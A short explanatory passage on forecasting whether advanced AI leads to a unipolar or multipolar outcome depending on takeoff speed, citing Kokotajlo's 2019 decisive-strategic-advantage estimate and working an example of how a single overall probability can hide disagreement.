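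A search found no published probability of a multipolar outcome conditional on takeoff speed. The closest is Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate, part of an argument about slow takeoff, of at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The estimate does not cover whether anyone would use that advantage, and Kokotajlo later retracted part of his reasoning.

A single overall figure can hide most of the disagreement. Suppose two people agree that the chance of a unipolar outcome is 90 per cent after a fast takeoff and 30 per cent after a slow one. If one gives a fast takeoff a 57 per cent chance and the other gives it 10 per cent, their overall estimates will be 64 per cent, which matches the market's, and 36 per cent.
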